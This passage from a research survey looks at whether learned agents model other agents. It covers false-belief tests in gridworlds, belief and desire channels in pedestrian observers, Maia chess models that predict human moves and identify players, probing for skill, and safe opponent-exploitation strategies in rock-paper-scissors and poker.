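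*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) describes a more recent contest over food in which fog hides most of the map. One part of the agent predicts which food its opponent is heading for, even when the opponent is out of sight, and passes the prediction to the part that chooses moves. The scripted opponents act on beliefs about where food is, which can be false, but the agent learns to predict only their destinations.

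### Training on some beliefs and testing on others

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) presents a feeding contest that involves false beliefs. A large treat and a small one go into two of five boxes and may then change places. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent goes to the best treat it knows about and wins any box that both players choose, so the agent has to find the best treat that the opponent won't take.

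Obvious shortcuts fail in some trials. Suppose the large treat goes into box A while the wall blocks the opponent's view, and the opponent then sees the small treat go into box B. The wall then goes back up, and the treats change places. The opponent goes to box B for the small treat and finds the large one. An agent with the rule "take the large treat if the opponent hasn't seen it" would also choose box B and end up with nothing, when it should have taken the small treat in box A.

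The opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each of the two treats, which gives nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues trained a network with a memory on different sets of these combinations. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and gave the network the correct box for each training trial. The network scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial it had trained on, including when it had trained on all nine combinations.

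The more informative test followed a design by Penn and Povinelli. The network was trained on trials with no opponent and trials in which the opponent knew where both treats were. It was then tested on trials in which the opponent had missed something, and it did not generalise well. Its accuracy was nearly perfect where the best treat was usually the same size as in training, but low elsewhere. The network had probably learned the rule "take the small treat if there is an opponent". Michelson and colleagues conclude that it tends to learn "shallow mechanical patterns". They suggest probing its activations for the opponent's beliefs, but did not do so in this study.

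In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda looked for the step that fails. They wrote a program with separate parts for working out what each player sees, what each believes and which box each will choose. The program solved every trial when all its parts used hand-written rules. They then replaced one part at a time with a small network, which learned only from whether the program's final choice was correct.

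The part that detects when the opponent's view is blocked generalised worst. After training on the simpler trials, the program with this learned part chose correctly in only 40% to 52% of the hardest trials, which include every trial with a false belief. Choosing a box at random would score 20%. The rest of the program could already infer the opponent's belief from what the opponent had seen and use that belief to choose a box, so the low score came from failing to learn when the opponent could see.

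Simulation theory suggests fixing this by letting the agent reuse what it has learned about its own perception and beliefs. Michelson and colleagues made corresponding parts for the two players share weights, but this did not consistently help. One reason may be that nothing ever blocks the agent's own view, so it has no experience of missing an event. Hiding random parts of the sequence from the agent during training did not consistently help either.

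### Controls for a false-belief test

A network that passes a false-belief test may still be using a shortcut. Suppose bread starts in room 1 of the food building and a rival who wants it has seen it there. The table shows where the rival will go in four trials and whether each of three simple rules predicts this correctly.

| What happens to the bread | Rival goes to | "It goes where the bread is" | "It goes where the bread started" | "If it missed a move, it goes to a wrong room" |
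|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to room 3 in the rival's sight | 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Moves to room 3 out of sight | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Moves to room 3 in sight, then back out of sight | 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Moves to room 3 and back, both out of sight | 1 | Right | Right | Wrong |

A standard false-belief test uses only the second trial, which two of the three rules pass. The last rule fails the fourth trial because the rival has missed two moves but is still right by luck. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda want future tests to include such lucky beliefs. In Standoff, some of the trials in which the two treats swap places twice and end up where they started were the hardest for networks trained with an opponent.

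True-belief and false-belief trials should differ only in what the rival can see, for example because a door is open or closed. The rival should follow the same path, at the same speed and the same distance from the bread, in every trial. *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020) describes a suitable layout, in which two cubes trade places, both agents return to their starting points, and the other agent either has or hasn't seen the swap. The researchers programmed the agents' beliefs by hand, so the study provides no evidence about what networks learn.

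The rule "the rival goes where it last saw the bread" passes all four trials. If training included swaps behind closed doors, a network could instead have learned a cruder rule, "if the door was closed, the rival goes to the old room". Blocking the rival's sight in a new way, such as with darkness or a curtain, would expose this. As in the goggles test, the agent should first learn what the new obstacle does by being behind it, without seeing how a rival behaves there.

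A false-belief test can change the rival's goal while keeping its belief the same. Suppose the rival saw bread in room 1 and cheese in room 2, and the foods were then swapped out of its sight. It should go to room 1 if it wants bread and to room 2 if it wants cheese. A network that has stored only "this rival is heading for room 1" will fail if the rival's goal changes after the swap. ToMnet's test included agents with four different favourites, but all four also appeared in training, so the test did not cover new combinations of belief and goal.

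A researcher can test the decoded belief by editing it. If the researcher changes the part of the activations that records where the rival last saw the bread, the predicted destination should change to the room the edit specifies. If the agent competes with the rival, its own choice should change too. In Standoff, for instance, an agent edited to represent its opponent as aware of the large treat should switch to the small one.

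### How much a behaviour rule leaves unexplained

Defenders of these tests can reply that "it goes where it last saw the bread" is hardly an alternative explanation. A network that follows this rule must keep a record of what the rival has seen, separate from its own information. If the record also works when curtains or darkness block the rival's view, and for cheese as well as bread, it functions as a registration in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind. This is a good reply for the agent-specific claim, but not for the factored claim.

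Rabinowitz and colleagues offer a more general defence. Like Dennett, they judge a model of others by how useful it is for prediction and planning, so ToMnet's success counts in its favour whatever its internal variables look like. But the Standoff study describes ToMnet as effective only when test situations resemble training ones, which is a serious weakness by the same standard.

Defenders can also argue that the failures reflect narrow training. A young chimpanzee has spent years among other chimpanzees before it enters an experiment, while the Standoff network was trained only on boxes, treats and walls. Even chimpanzees in a similar contest could tell informed from misinformed opponents only when one treat was involved, and not when the opponent knew about one treat and was wrong about another. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda cite work by Tadeg Quillien and Max Taylor-Davies, who found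 that agents with limited resources do better to track what others know than what others believe. An agent could therefore fail a false-belief test and still represent whether its rival knows where the food is. These points don't change the conclusion about the network that failed, but they are reasons not to conclude that networks in general can't learn to represent beliefs.

### Editing beliefs and desires separately

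Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built an observer that allows the last of the four controls. It watches simulated pedestrians, each of whom chooses among 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. The observer predicts where a pedestrian is going from

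goal = F(π̂, b̂, z),

where π̂ is its estimate of the pedestrian's preferences, b̂ its estimate of which places the pedestrian believes are open, and z a summary of the path so far. Unlike ToMnet's predicted beliefs, b̂ feeds into the prediction of behaviour, so changing it can change the predicted destination.

Doering and colleagues excluded two patterns of false belief from training. The table shows how often the observer correctly predicted the destination of new pedestrians with these beliefs. The second row shows results for a network that was trained on the same preference and belief labels but didn't have to base its prediction on its estimates of those preferences and beliefs. Guessing would be correct about 4% of the time.

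| Observer | Half the path seen | Whole path seen |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Same labels, no separate channels | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Separate channels for preferences and beliefs | 38.0% | 55.9% |

The separate channels clearly helped with unfamiliar beliefs, but the edits suggest that most of the benefit came from preferences. With half the path seen, replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone seeking another type of place raised the predicted probability of that type by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on how the researchers built the replacement. Marking the pedestrian's real destination as "believed closed" lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. The 1.5-point drop was no longer clearly significant once the researchers accounted for repeated observations of the same pedestrians.

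In the simulation, pedestrians never go to a place they believe is closed. An observer that fully used the belief should therefore have cut the probability of a pedestrian going there to almost zero. In a separate comparison on familiar patterns of belief, removing the belief channel changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The belief estimates were also poor. They were right for 76.1% of places, but always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, because nobody in the simulation believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed. Training deliberately gave extra weight to the closed places, which lowers overall accuracy somewhat but helps the observer detect more false beliefs. The observer did detect some, and it detected more when Doering and colleagues gave the pedestrians more false beliefs. The rarity of false beliefs in the training data therefore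 probably explains part of the weakness, although beliefs remained harder to infer than preferences even when false beliefs were more common.

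## Examining models trained on human games for players' styles and weaknesses

In false-belief tests on simulated agents, researchers can program what each agent believes. Records of human games contain only moves, ratings and sometimes clock times, not what the players believed. But a network that learns to predict human moves has to predict mistakes too, and may learn something about the players who make them.

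### Predicting the human move instead of the best one

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess network similar to AlphaZero's. Maia is trained to predict the moves people played on Lichess instead of the moves a search would select. It has nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in that band. A rating summarizes a player's results in one number, and the average on Lichess was 1525. Maia predicts each move in a single pass through the network, without search. Adding even a small search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

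The table shows how often each kind of engine predicted the human move for players rated 1100 to 1900.

| Engine | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited to various search depths | 33–41% |
| Leela, at various stages of training | At most 46% |
| Maia, all nine versions | 46–53% |

No predictor could come close to 100% accuracy, because players choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of players take a pawn and 40% retreat, the best single guess is right 60% of the time.

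Developers usually make an engine easier to beat by limiting its search, but this doesn't make its mistakes resemble a human's. The version of Stockfish that searched deepest was better than the others at predicting human moves, even those of fairly weak players. But each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had trained on. Human errors therefore change with skill in a regular way that a network can learn.

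A separate network predicted blunders, defined as moves that reduce a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, it was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board. Adding the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's score for the position raised this to 71.7%. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the board, and a network can learn which positions are easy to get wrong without representing anything about the player.

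### From rating bands to individuals

In 2022, the Maia researchers adapted their networks to 400 individual players. Carlson's *Matilda* (2026) reports that this improved predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 games per player, and that 1,000 games were too few to help. Maia-2 (2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. Its extension, Maia4All, models an individual player instead of a rating group. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), it matches a new player to a set of prototype players, then adjusts the result using as few as 20 games.

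Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers:

e(k) = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

A rating of 1500, for example, is 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games. The table includes Allie, a competing model whose input is the game's sequence of moves.

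| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-3 improves on Maia-2 partly because it receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, while Maia-2 receives only the current position. Without the earlier positions, Maia-3's accuracy falls substantially. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal players' plans and weaknesses. These moves could also help in simpler ways, for instance by showing which piece the opponent just moved.

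None of the Maia models takes the clock as an input. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) added it to Maia-3's design. Their model correctly predicted 57.9% of moves in a newer set of games, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3 under the same rules. Its lead was almost 5 percentage points when players had less than 5% of their time left, a situation excluded from Maia-3's training data.

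### Identifying players from their moves

Stylometry traditionally means identifying an author from a text. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022; first presented in 2021) identifies chess players from their moves. Its network turns each of a player's moves in a game into a list of numbers, then combines these into one list of 512 numbers for the game. The average of these lists over many games is the player's vector. To identify an unknown player, the program computes a vector from that player's games and finds the candidate with the most similar vector.

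Training uses batches of 20 games from each of 40 players. For each game, the network minimises

L = −S(own) + log Σ exp S(k), summed over all 40 players k,

where S(k) measures how similar the game is to player k's average and S(own) is the score for the player who really played it. If a game scores 4 with its own player and 1 with each of the others, the loss is 1.08. If the score with its own player rises to 8, the loss falls to 0.03. Training therefore pulls each player's games together and pushes different players apart.

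The method chose the right player 98% of the time when given 100 known games for each candidate and 100 games by the unknown player. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of candidates in that test as 2,844, so a random guess would be right about 0.035% of the time. That paper's method identified players from 100 games with 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 candidates, after training on other games by the same people.

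Part of what identifies a player is memorised, because many people repeat the same openings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore built a comparison method that uses only five opening moves, and a version of the task that can leave out the first 15 moves of each game.

A player can be identified from many games even if each one carries only a small trace of their style. With 47,864 candidates, the odds against any one of them start at 47,863 to 1. If games were independent pieces of evidence, each would have to favour the right player by a factor of only about 1.15 to reach 94% certainty after 100 games. This helps explain why a style can be easy to identify and still add little to the prediction of a single move. When Carlson gave a model a vector for each club player, its average prediction error fell by only 1.1%. The vectors captured more than the players' ratings, since a linear probe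 on them could explain only 12% of the variation in those ratings.

These results matter for proposals such as Kumar and Garrabrant's, which would keep some AI systems from learning about people. If a developer removed all prose from the training data but kept records of human games, the data would still contain information about people's skill, habits and mistakes, in enough detail to tell thousands of them apart. Records of driving or code edits probably contain similar information. It would be safer to exclude records of human decisions as well as human writing, as self-play training does.

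The stylometry network was trained on games labeled by player, so its success shows only that moves contain information about who played them. Whether a system would learn to extract that information without such labels depends on what its training rewards. Training to predict human moves does reward it, since models of individual players predicted moves more accurately than the general model.

### A network that works out the player's skill

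Maia-3 receives the players' ratings, so a probe that read a rating from its activations would only recover an input. Probing is more informative in a network that never receives ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language-model-style network on the written moves of Lichess games, one character at a time. The network received no board, rules or ratings, but it learned to represent the board and use that representation, as Litman (2026) notes in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*.

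Karvonen also trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right about 90% of the time, clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network. Leaving out the players in between makes the task easier. A stronger baseline would be an engine's count of the player's mistakes so far, which might separate the two groups almost as well.

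To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen took its average activations in games by strong players and subtracted the average for weak players. Adding this "skill vector" during play made the network win up to 2.6 times as many games against a weak setting of Stockfish, while subtracting it made the network play worse. The largest gain came in games that began with random moves. Random moves resemble those of very weak players, so a network that predicts human moves can be expected to continue with weak ones, and adding the vector apparently counteracts this.

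This is good evidence for the ladder's second claim, that the network uses what the probe detects. But the vector may represent the quality of the game so far rather than a particular player's skill. A researcher could check this with games between a master and a beginner. If the network has a separate estimate for each player, editing the estimate for White should change the predictions for White's moves but not for Black's.

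### What changes as the requested rating rises

Litman's study, from September 2026, used Maia-3's rating input to look for changes inside a network whose weights stay fixed. He took a version with eight layers of 16 attention heads and raised the requested rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each step, he removed every head in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the computation,

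D = Σ l · m(l) / Σ m(l), summed over the layers l,

where m(l) is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in layer l. Suppose layer 2 has an effect of 3 and layer 6 has an effect of 1, which gives an average depth of 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average depth becomes 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Litman studied forks in Maia-3 in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces, and it increased at every step. The effect of one early head stayed roughly the same, while the effects of two deeper heads on knight forks grew four- to eightfold.

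The results don't support the idea that Maia-3 looks further ahead at higher ratings, as stronger human players do. Puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves shifted to later layers by similar amounts. Quiet moves that threatened nothing also shifted later, and so did blunders, even as the network gave them less probability. Processing in a later layer doesn't necessarily concern a later move in the game, and Leela's look-ahead takes place within a single pass through the network. Removing a head completely is also a crude intervention, since other heads may compensate, although Litman found the same trend with a measure that removes nothing.

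The study shows that the rating changes how the network computes a move, but it doesn't show whether the network still represents a threat that a weak player would miss. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in Maia-2. They collected more than a million positions where the network predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They then trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes averaged 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical fact varied by less than one percentage point across ratings.

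At ratings below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of these positions. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only its last layer on the best moves, separately for each kind of fact, and accuracy rose to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained that layer only on activations from the highest rating setting. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features linked to the relevant fact, which raised accuracy to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%.

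At low ratings, then, Maia-2 still represents the threat while it predicts a move that ignores it. This rules out the simple idea that the network imitates beginners by losing track of the threats they miss. It isn't very surprising that the threat remains readable, because Maia-2 receives the whole board at every rating. And since the new last layer learned from the right answers, its success doesn't show that Maia-2 had already found the best move and rejected it.

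### Errors, skill, style and reasons

The strongest evidence is that these models represent which errors players are likely to make in which positions, and how this changes with skill. Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the skill level as an input, while Karvonen's network estimates something close to it from the moves. Networks can also learn personal style, but the evidence comes from networks whose designers supplied players' identities or a separate vector for each player. It doesn't show that an ordinary move predictor develops a representation of style by itself.

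There is much less evidence that any of the models represents the reason for a particular error. The best evidence comes from Dziwniel and Lu, who kept the board fixed and changed only the clock and the record of recent thinking times. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. In those positions, the model blundered on 11.4% of moves with the real times and 9.0% with the times of an unhurried game. The model therefore uses time pressure, which is a real cause of errors, to predict them. But a lack of time makes many kinds of error more likely, so it doesn't explain what the player missed.

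Maia-2 partly meets the standard for the agent-specific claim, because its own information about a threat differs from the information that seems to guide the predicted move. But this difference may come from a general rule, such as "at this rating, give less weight to threats". To represent that a particular player has overlooked a threat, Maia-2 would need a variable for what that player has or hasn't noticed.

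### A test for an overlooked threat

Chess players can overlook a piece even though the whole board is visible. Suppose White leaves a rook where one of Black's bishops can take it, and Black misses the chance. White's mistake suggests that White is a weak player, but also that White may have overlooked that bishop in particular. A few moves later, White has three tempting moves that would each lose a piece: one to the same bishop, one to Black's other bishop and one to a knight.

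A researcher could compare the network's predictions for this position with its predictions for the same position reached without the earlier mistake. The ratings, the clock and the player's identity, if the network receives them, should stay the same. The table shows how the earlier mistake should change the probability of each later mistake.

| What the network represents | Same bishop | Other bishop | Knight |
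|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that are common in this position | No change | No change | No change |
| The player's skill | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| A personal weakness against bishops | Rises | Rises | No change |
| A threat that the player has overlooked | Rises | No change | No change |

The network's input must go back far enough in the game to include the first mistake. Karvonen's network receives all the moves, while Maia-3 receives only eight positions. The researcher should also check whether people who overlook a bishop once are more likely to overlook the same bishop again. If they aren't, learning the pattern in the last row would not have helped the network predict human moves, so failing to find that pattern would be little evidence about what such networks can represent.

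Even that pattern could come from a behavioural rule that a player who leaves a piece where this bishop can take it will do so again. The researcher should therefore add games in which, after White's first mistake, the bishop captures a pawn or gives check as a reminder that it is there. White must now have noticed the bishop, so the probability of losing a piece to it should fall, although the mistake is still in the record. The researcher should keep some combinations of mistake and reminder out of the training data for use in the test.

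Activation patching would complete the test by copying the proposed variable from the game with the mistake into the game without it. The patch should make only the same-bishop error more likely, and a probe should decode the bishop's threat equally well before and after it. If the threat became harder to decode, the network might be predicting the error because the patch had damaged its own representation of the bishop, rather than because it represents White as having lost track of the bishop.

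## Comparing equilibrium play with play tuned to exploit people

Maia predicts human mistakes but does not exploit them. An agent that plays to win could, and researchers can test for this without reading its activations by pairing it with players who have different weaknesses and checking whether its play changes. If its play doesn't change, the agent may still have detected a weakness, because it can have good reasons not to exploit it.

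### The risk of exploiting a habit

The rock-paper-scissors player described earlier chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, equilibrium play averages 0 points a round, while always playing paper averages 0.25. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, an agent that always plays paper loses 1 point a round, as much as it gained on average over four earlier rounds.

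The agent also needs time to detect the habit. Five rocks in the first ten rounds are only 1.8 times as likely from this opponent as from one who chooses evenly, while 20 rocks in 40 rounds are about ten times as likely. An agent that hasn't adapted after ten rounds may not have enough evidence yet. People also adapt, so a person who faced an agent that always played paper would probably soon switch to scissors. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had people play 300 rounds against each other and found strong evidence that they exploited patterns in their opponents' play.

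### Restricted Nash responses

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed limiting an agent to strategies that can lose no more than a chosen amount, ε, below the value of the game. The best such strategy is hard to compute in larger games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a more practical method, the restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows a model, σ_fix, with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's strategy is then

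σ* = argmax over σ of [p · u(σ, σ_fix) + (1 − p) · min u(σ, σ₂)],

where u is the agent's average score and the minimum is over all the opponent's possible strategies σ₂. The value of p expresses how far the designer trusts the model. For the opponent who favours rock, the formula gives three different strategies.

| Trust in the model, p | Agent's strategy | Average score if the model is right | Worst average score |
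|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each sign a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The strategy in the middle row keeps two thirds of the best response's gain with one third of its risk. A simpler approach is to mix the best response with equilibrium play, which *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates with matching pennies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that follows "always paper" two thirds of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise also gains 0.17 but can lose 0.67. The restricted response is safer because it plays rock whenever it doesn't play paper, and rock beats scissors, the move that beats paper.

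Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. One opponent, A60, was a program with large flaws. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand (a player who always folds loses 750). The last column gives the average result against seven other programs, including the equilibrium program.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against the other seven |
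|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 51 |

The best response lost to all seven of the other programs. The restricted response avoided heavy losses, but it gave up most of the possible gain against A60 and did worse than equilibrium play against the rest. It gave up much less against a program with less serious flaws, winning 112 compared with the best response's 118.

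None of these strategies changes during a match. The restricted response to A60 exploits A60 from the first hand because the researchers studied A60 in advance, so high winnings against one opponent are not evidence that an agent adapts.

Johanson and colleagues also built a player that adapts by switching between four restricted responses. It chose among them using only a record of how often it had tried each one and how much each had won, with no description of how its current opponent played. In 1,000-hand matches, it beat two unfamiliar programs by more than the equilibrium strategy did.

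### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that plays many rounds can also exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game on average, as Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. They had earlier conjectured that such a guarantee was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The agent keeps a running balance of how much the opponent has lost through *gifts*, which are mistakes that lose even against an equilibrium strategy, and risks no more than that amount.

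Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every sign averages 0 against the equilibrium strategy. An agent therefore can't exploit the opponent who favours rock without some risk of falling below 0. Now add a fourth sign, feather, which loses to the other three. The agent starts with a balance k of 0 and updates it after each round by

k ← k + u(σ, a) − v,

where σ is the agent's strategy in that round, a is the opponent's action and v is the value of the game, here 0. While the agent plays its equilibrium strategy, rock, paper and scissors leave the balance unchanged, but a feather raises it to 1. The agent can now afford one round of "always paper", which can lose at most 1. If the opponent plays scissors, the balance returns to 0 and the agent goes back to equilibrium play. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2.

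The balance records only what past mistakes were worth, so the agent needs a separate model of the opponent to choose paper over the other signs. An agent with a perfect model and a balance of zero will still follow its equilibrium strategy.

Programs for large games usually have only an approximate equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini changed the guarantee. On average, their agent will do no worse than the worst-case result of the strategy it started with.

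*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that checks each new strategy before using it. The program counts how often its opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when statistical evidence indicates that it differs from the equilibrium frequency by more than 10 percentage points. It then computes a restricted response, calculates the most this strategy could lose on average and discards it if that loss exceeds a set limit. An error in the opponent model can therefore reduce the gain but can't push the expected loss over the limit.

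Against 24 scripted opponents, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for strong evidence and then exploits fully. A mixture of best response and equilibrium play, based on the same estimates, exceeded the budget about 14-fold. These opponents never changed their strategies, so the gains might be smaller against people. But the results show that a table of action frequencies is enough to exploit opponents profitably.

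### Poker programs with and without opponent models

Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands against professionals without adapting to any of them. Equilibrium play carries no guarantee with six players, so this success doesn't follow from theory. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes how restricted responses might extend to such games by assuming that each opponent follows a model with some probability.

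Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, took the opposite approach and estimated the opponent's whole strategy. Their program starts with a probability for each possible strategy β and updates it after every hand:

P(β | hands) ∝ P(β) · Π P(hand | β), multiplied over all the hands played.

If both players show their cards at the end, the program can check how likely β was to take those actions with those cards. If someone folds, it has to add up the probabilities over every hand the opponent might have held, which makes the evidence weaker. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common, and a cautious player and a bluffer both bet all their strong hands, but the cautious player bets 10% of weak hands and the bluffer bets 70%. The bluffer is then about 1.5 times as likely to make a bet when the cards stay hidden (85% against 55%), but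 seven times as likely to make one when the hand is shown to be weak.

For Texas hold'em, an expert reduced the possible strategies to ten parameters. Five describe how the opponent plays, such as how often they bluff compared with the ideal rate. The other five describe how the opponent thinks the program plays. Unlike most agents in earlier sections, the program therefore has separate variables for its opponent's beliefs about it, but people defined those variables.

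Southey and colleagues tested the program over matches of 200 hands. In Leduc hold'em, it exploited opponents drawn from its own starting distribution better than an established program that counted frequencies, but its advantage in Texas hold'em was small. The frequency-counting program could wrongly infer that its opponent always held a winning hand and begin to fold, which kept hidden the cards that would have corrected the error. Opponents drawn from the starting distribution are the easiest possible test for a Bayesian program, the method assumes that a player's strategy never changes, and the experiments did not include people.

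*Playing the Player* (Paterson and Sanders, 2025) describes Patrick, a commercial poker system that played against people. Its designers defined categories of player, such as "Rock", "Fish" and "Calling Station", based mainly on how many hands a player enters and how aggressively they bet. Patrick assigns each opponent to a category, then collects statistics on that individual. For example, if a player folds to a second bet 80% of the time, one component recommends bluffing regardless of Patrick's cards. Another component uses the opponent's category to simulate how they might interpret Patrick's bets.

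In early 2023, Patrick played 64,267 hands against 7,159 people at stakes of one and two cents. It won 13.8 big blinds per 100 hands before the site's fees and 3.7 after fees and a rebate. Paterson and Sanders put the margin of error at about 2 big blinds, but also report swings of up to 18 in stretches of 10,000 hands. If such stretches typically varied that much, the standard error for the whole trial would be closer to 3, and luck could explain the final profit, though probably not the much larger result before fees.

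It is much less clear that Patrick won because it modelled its opponents. The trial included no version of Patrick with the opponent statistics switched off, and its general strategy might have beaten beginners without them. The opponents were also far weaker than those Pluribus faced, so the two win rates can't show which approach is better.

Paterson and Sanders object that Pluribus lost chips in its match and came out ahead only after a statistical correction for luck. This is a fair reason for caution about the size of its win, but such corrections are meant to reduce noise without changing the expected result. Their account of rival programs also has at least one error, since it says Libratus's match lasted 10,000 hands instead of 120,000.

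### Chess engines adjusted for weaker opponents

Chess has no hidden cards, but an engine can still gain by expecting mistakes. The simplest adjustment is a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat a draw as slightly bad:

V = P(win) − P(loss) − c · P(draw),

where c is the amount of contempt. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw and another gives a 30% chance of a win, 35% of a draw and 35% of a loss. With c = 0, the draw is worth 0 and the riskier move −0.05, so the engine takes the draw. With c = 0.2, the values are −0.20 and −0.12, and the engine plays on.

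Contempt does not encode which mistakes an opponent is likely to make. In the earlier example, a self-play engine learned a value of about −0.9 for a move that loses to one difficult reply. With a contempt of 0.2, it would still take the draw, even against an opponent who would miss that reply 70% of the time.

Leela's developers have also trained networks to give material odds, starting the game without a piece such as a knight or the queen. Ordinary self-play prepares a network poorly for this. A copy of the agent with an extra queen would win almost every game, so the value network would learn that nearly every position is lost, and its estimates would barely distinguish moves that are difficult for a weaker player to answer from moves that aren't. Training against a weaker opponent can produce more useful estimates, and the network's weights then store information about the mistakes that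 opponent tends to make. Whether this helps against people depends on how closely those mistakes resemble theirs, and engines with limited search make mistakes quite unlike a person's.

These systems store their information about opponents' errors in very different places.

| System | Where the information is | Does it change during a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt | One number chosen by the user | No |
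| Odds network trained against a weaker opponent | The network's weights | No |
| Restricted Nash response | The model used to compute the strategy | No |
| Bayes' Bluff | Probabilities for each possible strategy | Yes |
| Patrick | Hand-written categories and statistics on each player | Yes |

A probe would be most informative on the odds network, because the designers of the other systems already know what the relevant variables mean. Even if a probe found the likely error in a position, that would not show that the network distinguishes one opponent from another.

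### Interpreting a failure or success

An agent that doesn't adapt may still have an opponent model. In the rock-paper-scissors table, an agent with the correct model and 60% trust in it chooses each sign a third of the time, so its play is indistinguishable from that of an agent with no model. An agent might also not adapt because its balance of gifts is empty or because it has too little evidence to act on. Before concluding that a learned agent has no model, a researcher should run longer matches and probe its activations for the opponent's habit.

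Successful exploitation, on the other hand, may require knowing only how often an opponent makes an error. Suppose Patrick bets the size of the pot against a player who folds 80% of the time, and he always loses when the player calls. The bluff earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 pots, whether the player folds out of fear, because of a false belief about Patrick's hand, or by mistake.

A player's reason for folding starts to matter when circumstances change. Two tournament players might each fold 80% of the time for different reasons. The first has never seen the agent bluff and thinks its bets always mean strong cards. The second knows that the agent bluffs, but will win a prize by surviving a few more hands. If both then see the agent reveal a bluff against someone else, the first has a reason to call more often, while the second still has a reason to fold.

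An agent that tracks only frequencies will keep bluffing both players until one of them starts to call. An agent that represents the first player's belief and the second player's goal should bluff the first player less even before that player calls a bet. The researcher would have to leave this combination of a revealed bluff and a nearby prize out of training, because otherwise the agent could simply have learned the right response to each player.
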